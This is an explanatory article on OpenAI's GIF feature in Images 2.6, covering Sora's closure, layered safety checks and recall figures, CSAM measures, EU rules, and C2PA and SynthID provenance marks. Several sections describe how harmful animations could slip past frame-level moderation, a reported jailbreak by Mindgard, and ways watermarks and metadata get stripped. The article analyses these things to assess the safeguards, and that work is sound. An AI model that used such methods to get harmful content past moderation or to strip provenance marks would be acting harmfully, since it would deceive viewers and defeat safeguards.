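| Audience | A public feed inside the app | Whoever the user sends it to |

OpenAI's basketball example shows how much movement in a GIF differs from movement in a Sora clip. In nine frames a fifth of a second apart, the ball might be in the player's hands, then against the backboard, then on the floor. Viewers fill in the path between those points, so a GIF can hide mistakes that people noticed in Sora clips, which had to show the whole path.

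A GIF can last much longer than two seconds. A developer who asks for sixteen frames and holds each for two seconds, the longest delay OpenAI recommends, gets a 32-second loop. The result is a slide show, which could work for a recipe or assembly instructions but would be useless for showing a person walking.

GIFs have no sound, so characters can't speak, which rules out many of the jokes people made with Sora. A caption can replace a short line of dialogue, though, and reaction GIFs are normally silent, so the person receiving one doesn't have to turn the sound on.

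The lack of a feed may matter more to OpenAI than the lack of sound. Without a feed, the company has nowhere to show ads between clips, but it also doesn't have to keep people scrolling or decide which clips to recommend to strangers. Someone who makes a GIF of their cat in ChatGPT sends it to friends through another company's app, and that company pays to deliver it.

So GIFs replace Sora for only some of its users. Someone who used Sora to put a friend in a silly scene for a group chat may be happy with a two-second loop, but a filmmaker who needed a shot of a car driving down a mountain road gets at most an animated storyboard.

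### Is Sora coming back?

Sora may return through another company. In September 2026 The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that Katzenberg, a veteran Hollywood executive, was starting a company with Peebles to train video models for film-makers. In October the same outlet reported that OpenAI was planning to revive Sora. 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, describes the talks:

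- The new company would get access to Sora, adapt it, and sell software or services based on it.
- The two sides hadn't settled whether it would receive the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. AI companies usually guard these closely, though Peebles already knows how OpenAI built and trained Sora.
- OpenAI would receive a stake in the new company. Nobody has disclosed the size.

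Neither company had commented publicly by 13 October. No outcome seems to have emerged since, and there appear to be no reports from November or early December of a new video product from OpenAI itself.

The plan makes sense given what Sora cost. A film studio that would otherwise send a crew up a mountain can easily pay several dollars for each clip, including twenty failed attempts, while a teenager making a joke for a free app can't. A stake in the new company would also let OpenAI profit if the business succeeded, possibly without supplying the computers.

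xAI and Google continued to develop AI video while OpenAI was cutting what The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* called server-intensive "side projects". By the autumn, the field was enjoying a "quiet renaissance", according to The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off*, and Utopai, a video company, had reached a value of at least $1 billion. This suggests that customers for AI video exist and that OpenAI left because it had better uses for its computers.

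### Are GIFs a replacement for Sora?

The timing alone is weak evidence that OpenAI added GIFs as a return to moving pictures after Sora. GIFs arrived 41 days after Sora's API ended and just over six months after the app ended. But OpenAI had been releasing image models every few months anyway, so almost any new image feature in 2026 would have appeared shortly before or after some stage of Sora's closure.

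Lower cost is a better explanation for the GIFs. OpenAI was short of computing power when it closed Sora, and a ten-second video has roughly 94 times as many pixels as the default GIF. The difference in computing is hard to know from pixel counts, because video models work on compressed data. Images 2.6 makes both the GIFs and the still pictures, so OpenAI also avoids the expense of a second model. Sora needed its own model, app and staff.

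The best evidence for a connection is OpenAI's plan to offer video inside ChatGPT, which it abandoned in March. OpenAI evidently thought ChatGPT users would want to make moving images, and they now can with GIFs. On the old Sora 2 page, OpenAI suggests that visitors try making images in ChatGPT instead. It probably posted that notice when the app closed in April, long before ChatGPT had the new GIFs, so it can't have meant them as a substitute unless it was planning very far ahead.

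A simpler explanation doesn't involve Sora. People had been making GIFs with OpenAI's image models for months, and the models were getting better at drawing the same subject repeatedly. Once a model can do that, a GIF maker needs little more than a program to order the frames and an editor to fix them. In the API, OpenAI treats GIF as another file format alongside PNG and JPEG.

OpenAI's presentation also fits this explanation. Its launch post offers GIFs as a way to "bring motion to your images", with mascots and product shots as examples. OpenAI promises to keep these same characters and products consistent during ordinary edits. The post doesn't appear to mention Sora. gen-ai.news describes the feature as closer to light motion graphics, such as a moving logo or banner, than to real video generation. No named commentator seems to have argued that GIFs are Sora's successor.

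OpenAI's handling of Sora also suggests that the company has given up on making videos for the general public, at least for now, and is content to let its image model cover the simplest cases. It still had a model that could produce far better movement than Images 2.6. It could have offered two-second silent Sora clips inside ChatGPT as a small replacement for the app, at a fraction of the cost of the old clips. Instead, it shut down the API and discussed letting another company sell the model.

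OpenAI could have used Sora's training videos, or what the Sora team learned about movement, to develop Images 2.6, but it hasn't disclosed any such link. If OpenAI added sound to its GIFs, or let users export them as video files of ten seconds or more, it would be competing with Google and xAI in video again and would face the same costs it escaped by closing Sora.

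## How well does OpenAI catch harmful GIFs?

OpenAI reports that the safety check it added for GIFs in Images 2.6 flags 77.7% of the GIFs that break its rules. Other checks come before this one, so the share of harmful requests that succeed should be much lower than the 22.3% this check misses.

OpenAI has to catch harmful GIFs before users get the files, because it can't see or remove a GIF once it is in a private chat on another company's app.

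### Harmless frames in a harmful loop

A check built for still pictures will catch many bad GIFs, because a violent or pornographic loop usually has at least one frame that breaks the rules on its own. GIFs are harder to catch when they are harmful only as a sequence. A man with a finger at the side of his neck could be scratching an itch, but if the finger then moves across his throat, he is making a threat. A raised arm could be a wave or a Nazi salute, depending on how it got there. A GIF of two clothed people standing close together can be sexual purely because of how they move. An objectionable message can also appear one word at a time, with each frame harmless by itself.

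A check of only one frame could also block a friendly GIF, because a single frame of a high five may look like a slap.

Judging the movement in a GIF requires all the frames in order. The simplest way to check them is to arrange them in a grid and give it to a model that can interpret images. Images 2.6 probably draws its frames on one canvas, in which case the grid already exists before the software cuts it up. But each frame takes up only a small part of the grid, and the grid doesn't show how fast the loop will play.

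A GIF can be harmful just because it flashes too fast. In December 2016 the journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who has epilepsy, had a seizure after a man sent him a flashing GIF on Twitter. The web's main accessibility guidelines advise against more than three flashes a second. Frames that alternate between light and dark flash two and a half times a second at the API's default delay, but five times a second at double speed. A short program could detect this flashing by measuring changes in brightness, without any AI.

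Frame editing also makes harmful GIFs harder to catch. A user can make a harmless GIF and then edit one frame, which may change the meaning of the whole animation. Checking only the new frame would miss this, so OpenAI would have to check the whole loop again after each edit.

### What happens to a request

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on risks, safeguards and safety tests, for each new image model. Its *Deployment safety* page lists the card for Images 2.6. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* explains the order of the checks most clearly, and describes a system built on the same foundations as the one for Images 2.0. Images 2.6 came out eight weeks after Images 2.5 and most likely keeps that system, with the GIF checks added.

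Suppose someone uploads a photo of a politician and asks for a realistic GIF of police leading him away in handcuffs.

1. A language model reads the request before it reaches the image generator and can refuse it.
2. A second model, the monitor, checks everything that goes into the generator, including the photo. OpenAI has trained it to reason about what a user is trying to do.
3. The system also considers the photo and the words together. The photo is an ordinary portrait, and an arrest is a normal thing to draw, but together they make a fake news picture. The overview of the safeguards that OpenAI published for Images 2.0 doesn't list this step.
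4. If the request gets this far, the model draws the picture, and the monitor checks the result before the user sees it.
5. For a GIF, the added check looks for violations in the animation.

OpenAI also reviews activity afterwards. For biological weapons, for example, it uses both automated systems and human reviewers, and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

The biological safeguards are there because a picture can contain instructions. OpenAI tested the 2.5 models with questions from its tests for language models. It had them draw their reasoning and final answer as an image, then graded the answer. Neither model reached the level OpenAI calls High, but OpenAI applied the safeguards for that level anyway. GIFs make this kind of misuse slightly easier to hide, because sixteen frames can show sixteen steps of a procedure, and a single step may look like ordinary kitchen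 work.

### Child sexual abuse material

In ChatGPT, OpenAI also checks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) immediately rather than in a later review. OpenAI describes two methods for checking files that people upload. Hash matching turns a picture into a short code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images, including a library from Thorn, a child-protection organisation. A classifier, also from Thorn, estimates whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse.

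Hash matching can stop someone from uploading a known abuse image to animate it. But the hash of a newly generated GIF isn't in any library, so only a classifier or a human reviewer can recognise the GIF as harmful.

Twelve days after the launch, OpenAI added consequences for users who look for abuse material in ChatGPT. The company will show a warning, remove the conversation and pause the person's access for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Repeated attempts can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. These measures apply to all of ChatGPT, so they should cover requests for GIFs.

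OpenAI released a new CSAM classifier in the same announcement, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. It offers the classifier to other organisations as a separate tool, so the published results aren't evidence about GIFs from Images 2.6.

The pause works because OpenAI knows which ChatGPT account made the request. A customer of a greeting-card app that uses the API may not have an OpenAI account. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* makes developers responsible for their users' compliance with the law, so the app's developer would have to find and ban that customer itself.

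### What does 77.7% recall mean?

Recall is the share of violating items that a check flags. If 1,000 violating GIFs reach OpenAI's check, it flags 777 and misses 223.

That doesn't mean that 22.3% of harmful requests produce a harmful GIF, and still less that 22.3% of the GIFs people see are harmful. The number that get through also depends on the earlier checks and on what the model draws. Suppose people make 1,000 harmful requests:

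| | Strong earlier checks | Weak earlier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Requests stopped before drawing | 700 | 300 |
| Requests that produce a harmless GIF | 200 | 200 |
| Violating GIFs that reach the check | 100 | 500 |
| GIFs the check flags | 78 | 389 |
| GIFs it misses | 22 | 111 |

The check is equally good in both columns, but five times as many harmful GIFs get through in the second. All the numbers except the recall are invented.

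The number of harmful GIFs also depends on how often people try to make them. If one GIF request in 1,000 is harmful and the earlier checks are strong, a million requests lead to 22 harmful GIFs. If one in 100 is harmful, they lead to about 220. OpenAI's weekly image count doesn't show how many requests broke the rules.

In practice, the check may catch fewer than 77.7% of the violating GIFs that reach it. The earlier checks remove the most obvious requests, so the violating GIFs that remain are probably harder to recognise than average. The figure would already account for this if OpenAI measured recall only on GIFs that had passed the earlier checks.

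A larger test also gives a more precise result. A check that flagged 101 of 130 violating GIFs would have a recall of 77.7%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. With 1,000 GIFs, the margin would be less than 3 points. Recall can also differ widely between categories. A check could average 77.7% while catching nearly all pornographic loops but only half of the threatening gestures.

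People can also try more than once. If each violating GIF had an independent 22.3% chance of passing the check, someone who got three of them to the check would have a 53% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, since a check that catches a gesture once will probably catch it again. The calculation still shows why OpenAI needs to act against accounts as well as individual GIFs.

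### False alarms

A check could reach 100% recall by flagging every GIF, so recall is only useful together with the false-alarm rate. Because nearly all GIFs are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can affect many people. Suppose a million GIFs reach the check and 1,000 of them break the rules. The check flags 777 of those. If it also flags 1% of the harmless ones, it blocks another 9,990, and only about 7% of the blocked GIFs break the rules. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that share rises to 44%.

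OpenAI can usually catch more harmful GIFs by lowering the check's threshold for blocking, but it will then block more harmless ones too. The 77.7% recall may partly reflect where OpenAI chose to set that threshold. A user whose dancing Santa is wrongly blocked loses a couple of minutes and gets a little annoyed, so OpenAI could accept a fair number of false alarms in the most serious categories, but it makes less sense to block thousands of high fives to catch one more rude gesture.

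### How did Images 2.5 do?

The results for the previous generation cover still pictures. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce images that break its rules, ran them through the whole system and sorted the outcomes automatically. With 2.5 Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, the system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe picture that got through. The unsafe share was 1.41% for 2.5 Flare and 1.64% for Images 2.0.

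OpenAI also gives the share of unsafe pictures that got through in each category:

| Category | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Flare | 2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.07% | 1.04% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 1.93% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.71% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 2.54% | 1.69% |
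| Wrongdoing | 2.45% | 3.27% | 2.86% |
| Other | 2.08% | 1.53% | 1.64% |
| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.41% | 1.09% |

Sunburst appears to let through a third fewer unsafe pictures than Images 2.0, but this could be due to chance. OpenAI gave each model the same prompts and compared the models in pairs, counting only the prompts on which their outcomes differed. None of the differences in unsafe pictures was statistically significant. The increase in harmless pictures was significant, so there is stronger evidence that the 2.5 models more often respond to a bad prompt by drawing something acceptable.

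Some of the categories are also small. The share of extremism prompts that got past the safeguards fell from 2.56% for Images 2.0 to zero, which fits a drop from one prompt to none in a set of just 39. With so few prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

The categories differ more in how the system avoids harm. With Sunburst, it blocked 89% of the sexual prompts but only 9% of the political ones, for which the model nearly always drew something harmless. That makes sense because a model can respond to a request for a nasty political picture by drawing an ordinary rally, while an explicit sexual request leaves less room for a harmless reading.

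Sunburst's 1.09% can't be compared directly with the 22.3% of violating GIFs that the new check misses, so the two figures don't show that GIFs are twenty times as dangerous. The 1.09% is a share of all the test prompts, most of which never led to a violating picture, while the 22.3% is a share of only the GIFs that break the rules. A closer match leaves out the prompts that led to harmless pictures. Of the remaining prompts, the system blocked about 95% with Sunburst and let 5% through. That still isn't a fair comparison with the 77.7% of violating GIFs that the new check catches, because the 95% measures all the checks together instead of one, on different material. The 95% would also be too high if some of the blocked prompts might have led to harmless pictures.

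OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may contain errors and that the results apply to a fixed set of prompts. People who want to get around the safeguards keep inventing new prompts. In June 2026 the British security startup Mindgard told the BBC that it had got ChatGPT to make sexualised and violent pictures, and OpenAI responded that it had added safeguards, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

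### Real people and children

OpenAI generally allows pictures of real people but forbids deceptive or degrading uses. In March 2025 it stopped blocking adult public figures by default and let them opt out instead. The card for Images 2.5 warns that, without safeguards, the model's greater realism could make political, sexual and other sensitive deepfakes more convincing.

Animation makes the line harder to draw. A photo of a senator at a podium records a real event, but a GIF in which she rolls her eyes at a grieving parent invents one, even though her face, the room and her clothes are real. Nine jerky frames would fool fewer people than a good video, but viewers expect GIFs to be jerky and may not notice other flaws at the size of a chat message.

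OpenAI can't check whether a private person has agreed to appear in a GIF. The same GIF of a colleague dancing could be a birthday joke he asked for or part of a campaign to humiliate him. The sender can also add a cruel caption in another app, which no check inside ChatGPT can catch. Better recall would therefore do little against this kind of bullying.

OpenAI's clearest rule on children is its ban on sexualising them. The company monitors its services for attempts to do so, and its child safety team reports the CSAM it finds. The card for Images 2.5 mentions several extra sets of tests for the riskiest categories involving minors, but the table of results has no separate row for them. The low rate for sexual images therefore can't show how well the system protects children. If the checks work properly, they shouldn't flag ordinary family pictures, such as a GIF of a toddler blowing out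 candles.

### Famous characters

Copyright isn't one of the categories in the Images 2.5 results, so a picture of a studio's cartoon mouse would presumably count as safe even if the studio objected. OpenAI's terms of use forbid people from infringing other people's rights, which leaves much of the responsibility with the user. When its image generator went viral in March 2025, OpenAI said it refused to imitate individual living artists but allowed the broader styles of studios.

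The GIFs that reviewers made around the launch don't test how Images 2.6 handles protected characters. Barlow animated his own cat, and Mstimaj used a gingerbread man and Santa. OpenAI's suggestion to animate "a brand mascot or character" is also harmless if the user owns the brand. But a small bakery's owl and a global company's mascot look much the same to an image model, even though only using the global company's mascot is likely to lead to a lawsuit.

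A useful test would compare characters with different copyright status. The version of Mickey Mouse from the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie* has been in the public domain in the United States since 2024, while later versions are still protected. A system that refuses to animate either version is too strict, and one that animates both leaves the copyright problem to the user. To pass, a system would have to distinguish the versions by details such as gloves and shoes and apply copyright law to each.

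OpenAI has a reason to be careful, because studios and publishers quickly objected to Sora. GIFs probably attract less attention because they have no public feed where a studio's lawyers can see its characters. Fans have also made GIFs from films and television for decades, though a company that sells a tool for making them is a more attractive legal target than a fan.

### What does the EU's nudification ban require?

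The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" began to apply on 2 December 2026, four weeks after Images 2.6 launched, as the European Commission announced that month. Nudification means using AI to make a sexual or naked picture of a real person without their consent. The ban, an amendment to the EU's AI Act, also covers AI-generated CSAM.

Apps made to undress people in photos are the obvious target. ChatGPT has a different purpose, but someone could try to use it that way. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to exempt systems with effective safety measures against such images. A general image tool therefore probably complies if its safeguards are good enough, even if someone gets past them.

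OpenAI's rules already forbid sexual deepfakes. Refusing every request to sexualise a real person is also the most practical way to comply, because the company can't tell from a photo whether that person has consented.

GIFs that undress someone add little difficulty, because at least one frame has to show the person undressed, and the existing check on single pictures can catch that frame. Sexual movement by a clothed person is harder to detect and may be harder to classify under the law.

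The 77.7% covers one check and isn't specific to nudification, so it isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI complies. A regulator would want to know how often the whole system fails when someone uploads a photo of a real person and asks for a sexual GIF. The closest published result is Sunburst's 0.52% for sexual prompts, which comes from still pictures and an earlier model. Fines for practices that the AI Act prohibits can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

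## Can a viewer tell that a GIF was made by AI?

Someone who receives an OpenAI GIF in a group chat will usually see nothing that identifies it as AI-made. OpenAI puts two invisible marks in the GIF, and the recipient would have to save the file and upload it to a checking tool to find them. By then the chat app may have removed one mark and converted the GIF to a file type the tool isn't built for.

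People aren't good at recognising AI pictures by eye. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Roca and colleagues at Microsoft analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz that mixed real and AI-generated pictures. The players were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They did best with portraits and worse with landscapes. Cooke and colleagues also tested video and sound in *As Good as a Coin Toss* (2024), and their 1,276 participants scored close to chance.

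Neither study used GIFs. Many GIFs are also cartoons, which are harder to judge. A viewer can look for impossible shadows in a supposed photo, but odd feathers on a cartoon owl could come from a model or from a person who draws owls that way.

### A signed record in the file

The first mark is C2PA metadata, which OpenAI also calls Content Credentials. It takes its name from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind the standard. OpenAI has added it to images since 2024. For a GIF, it works roughly like this:

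1. OpenAI's software writes a record of which company's tool made the file and when, and notes that the tool was an AI generator.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code, from the contents of the file and adds it to the record. Unlike the hashes that help find known abuse images, this one changes completely if a single pixel does.
3. It signs the record with a secret key that only OpenAI holds.
4. Later, a checking program confirms the signature, calculates the hash again and compares the two codes.

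If someone has since repainted the terrier's ear, the codes don't match and the record is invalid. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, warns against relying on an invalid record. A valid one is strong evidence, because nobody without OpenAI's key can produce its signature.

The C2PA standard covers GIFs. The GIF format lets software add blocks of extra data that players skip if they don't recognise them, and the usual instruction to loop is one of these blocks. Google hosts open-source code that extracts a C2PA record from such a block, where the record is stored in pieces of at most 255 bytes. Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.80.2*, the published source code of a C2PA software library, also includes a GIF reader.

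The record can be lost without changing how the picture looks. A program that opens the GIF and saves a new copy can leave out the block that contains the record.

### A pattern in the pixels

OpenAI added the second mark, SynthID, in May 2026 because metadata is easy to lose. SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, adds a pattern of tiny changes to the colours of the pixels. An encoder program adds the pattern, and a decoder program checks for it. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), the pattern should survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots.

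| | C2PA metadata | SynthID |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In a block of data beside the frames | In the pixels themselves |
| What it shows | OpenAI signed the file as AI-generated, often with the model and time | An OpenAI tool probably processed the picture |
| Who can read it | Anyone with C2PA software | Anyone with access to a suitable detector |
| Main weakness | Disappears when software rewrites the file | Fades with heavy cropping or compression |

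OpenAI offers a free web page that checks files for both marks. OpenAI lists the supported file types as images, audio files and PDFs. Developers can run the same kind of check through the API.

OpenAI lists GIF among the image formats that carry both marks. It seems to have added GIFs to the developer check only recently, since an earlier version of its guide names only PNG, JPEG and WebP.

### How much does a result prove?

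A positive result shows that an OpenAI tool handled the picture, but not how much of it the tool invented. If a newspaper photographer uses ChatGPT to brighten the sky in a real photo of a politician's arrest, the edited photo could carry the same marks as a completely made-up one, and the politician's supporters could point to them as proof that the arrest never happened. The marks also don't include the user's name or the prompt, so they can't show who made a GIF or why.

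A negative result proves much less. The checker looks only for OpenAI's marks, a limit that The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* also emphasised in May. Suppose that, of 100 suspicious GIFs, 20 come from OpenAI's models, 30 from other companies' models and 50 from people who used no AI. If the checker finds marks in 15 of OpenAI's 20, 85 GIFs are left, and 35 of those are AI-made. In this invented example, a negative result lowers the chance that a GIF is AI-made only from 50% to 41%.

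OpenAI also excludes API pictures from several models close to retirement, including GPT-Image-1.5, from its coverage. Homemade GIFs are another gap. If a developer makes nine pictures with GPT-Image-2 and joins them with a script, each frame may still contain the watermark, but the script will probably discard all nine signed records.

### What do 256 colours do to the watermark?

SynthID depends on colour differences too small to see. Reducing a frame to 256 colours for a GIF removes many of them, so an invisible watermark is hard to preserve.

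Suppose the watermark makes each pixel one level brighter, on a scale of 256 levels, and neighbouring colours in the palette are eight levels apart. In an area with gradual shading, rounding erases the change in about seven pixels out of eight and turns it into a change of eight levels in the other one. The average change is still one level, so a detector that combines thousands of pixels could find it, but rounding adds much more noise. Dithering also adds noise, but it keeps the average colour of each small area close to the original, which may help the detector.

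The watermark may or may not survive in a cartoon GIF. An owl drawn in ten flat colours leaves most of the palette free, so there may be room for the slightly different blues that form the watermark in the sky. But a converter that merges nearly identical shades to save space would make the sky a single blue and erase the pattern there.

Detection also depends on when OpenAI adds the watermark. If Images 2.6 draws all nine frames on one canvas, as seems likely, and OpenAI marks the canvas before cutting it up, each frame contains only a ninth of the pattern, much like a heavily cropped image. Marking each frame separately would avoid the problem. OpenAI hasn't said which it does, but it lists GIF as a supported format, so it presumably found that its detector could read GIFs.

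There seems to be no published test of how often the detector succeeds on GIFs. Gowal and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reported in *SynthID-Image* that the system had marked more than ten billion images and video frames, but that figure doesn't show whether the watermark can still be detected in a nine-frame loop with a small palette. A tester could make a hundred GIFs, run each through OpenAI's checker and count how many come back with SynthID detected. The tester would have to ignore the C2PA result, which is separate and could be positive even if the watermark had gone. People can also try to remove watermarks deliberately, and no current method resists every attempt.

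### Do edited frames stay marked?

If the terrier's owner corrects the fourth frame in ChatGPT, the new frame should be marked like the others, since it also comes from OpenAI's model. ChatGPT then has to produce a new file, which needs a new signed record because the old hash no longer matches.

ChatGPT can't edit uploaded animated GIFs, according to OpenAI's help text as quoted in Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Images 2.6 Explained* (2026), so anyone who has only the file, and not the conversation it came from, has to use another program. This is riskier because that program will probably drop the C2PA record or leave it invalid. The eight untouched frames may keep their watermark, unless the program reduces the colours again when it saves.

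If a GIF mixes real photos with AI-made pictures, the result could depend on how many frames the checker examines. OpenAI's guide describes one SynthID result per image, with no separate result for each frame. If a GIF contained eight real photos and one OpenAI picture, a positive result wouldn't show which frame triggered it, and a checker that looked only at the first frame might miss the OpenAI picture.

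### From ChatGPT to a group chat

This table covers what happens when the owner downloads and posts the GIF and other people share it. The first row follows from OpenAI's statement about GIFs. The other rows are inferences from OpenAI's more general warnings and from how the formats work.

| What happens to the GIF | C2PA metadata | SynthID |
|---|---|---|
| The owner downloads it from ChatGPT | Present | Present |
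| The owner emails the unchanged file | Survives | Survives |
| An app shrinks or recompresses it | Probably lost | Likely to survive if the change is small |
| An app converts it to video | Almost certainly lost | Uncertain |
| Someone trims the edges | Lost or invalid | Likely to survive |
| Someone crops it to the dog's face | Lost or invalid | May be lost |
| Someone records it from the screen | Lost | Uncertain |

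Apps such as X and Telegram convert many GIFs to silent video because video files are much smaller. Video can show millions of colours, but the conversion can't recover colour differences that the GIF had already lost, and video compression removes more fine detail.

The damage can also accumulate if, for example, a friend saves the video, crops out the doormat and posts it to another app, which compresses it again. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots as ways to lose metadata, so the C2PA record would probably be gone after the first step. SynthID might survive every step or fail at the last one.

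ChatGPT may remove the signed record from pictures uploaded to it. In *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes uploading an OpenAI-made PNG to a chat. OpenAI's checker found both marks in the original, but the copy in the chat seemed to contain only the basic parts of a PNG file, with no C2PA data. This is one person's observation, and it partly relies on ChatGPT's own description of the file. If it is correct, asking ChatGPT is not a reliable way to check whether a picture has a signed record.

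OpenAI lists no video format for its checker, so the best option for a viewer who gets the GIF as a video is probably to pause it and upload a screenshot. SynthID can survive a screenshot, though OpenAI warns that taking one may make the marks harder to detect. The pattern may be clearer in some frames than in others, so it makes sense to try two or three.

Few people will do this for a GIF of a dancing dog, so in practice viewers depend on the apps to read the marks and show a label, which the apps often failed to do in 2025. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test with a Sora video that carried C2PA metadata. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where viewers had to look for it. The same year, Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos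 across several large platforms and found labels on only about 30%. Both tests are more than a year old and neither was about GIFs, but GIFs probably wouldn't have been labeled more often.

### SVG files

An SVG has no pixels to hold a SynthID watermark, and converting it to a PNG doesn't add one. The image model's reference picture may well have had one, but the second model writes new code from that picture and wouldn't copy invisible changes in its colours.

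An SVG file could still carry a signed record, because Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.85.2*, a later version of the same library, can handle C2PA data in that format. SVG support seems to be older than GIF support, since an early format list in Docs.rs' *c2patool* includes SVG but not GIF. But OpenAI does not list SVG among the formats it marks or the formats its checker accepts, so an SVG logo from Images 2.6 may have no mark.

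A text watermark is a third possibility, because SVG code is text. OpenAI has one, called textGrain, which slightly shifts a language model's choice of words. It works badly on code, where the model has fewer plausible choices for what to write next. A designer could also erase much of the watermark by cleaning up the file.

### What does the law require?

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer AI generators to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. The marks must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 seems to have given systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Images 2.6 came out in November, so it may never have qualified for the extra time, which has now run out. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

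OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content. Drafts of it called for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and OpenAI uses both for GIFs. It is less certain what SVGs need. The code of practice exempts short snippets of computer code from watermarking, but an SVG logo appears to viewers as a picture, even though the file is code. A regulator might expect at least signed metadata, since the SVG format allows it.

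Under a separate rule in the Act, people who publish deepfakes (realistic AI content that could pass for real people or events) have to disclose that the content is artificial. A campaign group that posts a realistic GIF of a politician in handcuffs, for example, would need to tell viewers. The rule is lighter for obvious satire and doesn't cover purely personal use, such as sending a friend a GIF of your dog.

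Invisible marks don't satisfy that rule, and OpenAI tells customers that such marks don't replace visible labels. An earlier OpenAI help page suggests asking the model to include a visible OpenAI watermark. On a GIF, a label would look cleaner if it were added in another program, as with captions. But that program might remove the signed C2PA record from the campaign group's GIF.

China has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Its technical standard requires the text of a visible label on a picture to be at least 5% of the shorter side in height, or about 26 pixels on a 512 by 512 GIF. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, but Chinese platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels and warn viewers about content that appears to be AI-generated. A ChatGPT GIF reposted on Weibo could therefore get a warning that it didn't have in the original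 chat.

California's AI Transparency Act, which lawmakers had postponed to 2 August 2026, applies to AI generators with more than a million monthly users. The companies that run them must provide a free detection tool, put a hidden mark in pictures, video and audio, and give users the option of a visible label. From 1 January 2027, the law is also due to cover large social networks and mass messaging services. They will have to show users the provenance data they find in a file and, where technically feasible, stop knowingly removing it. This could keep the signed record attached when the terrier's owner posts the GIF.
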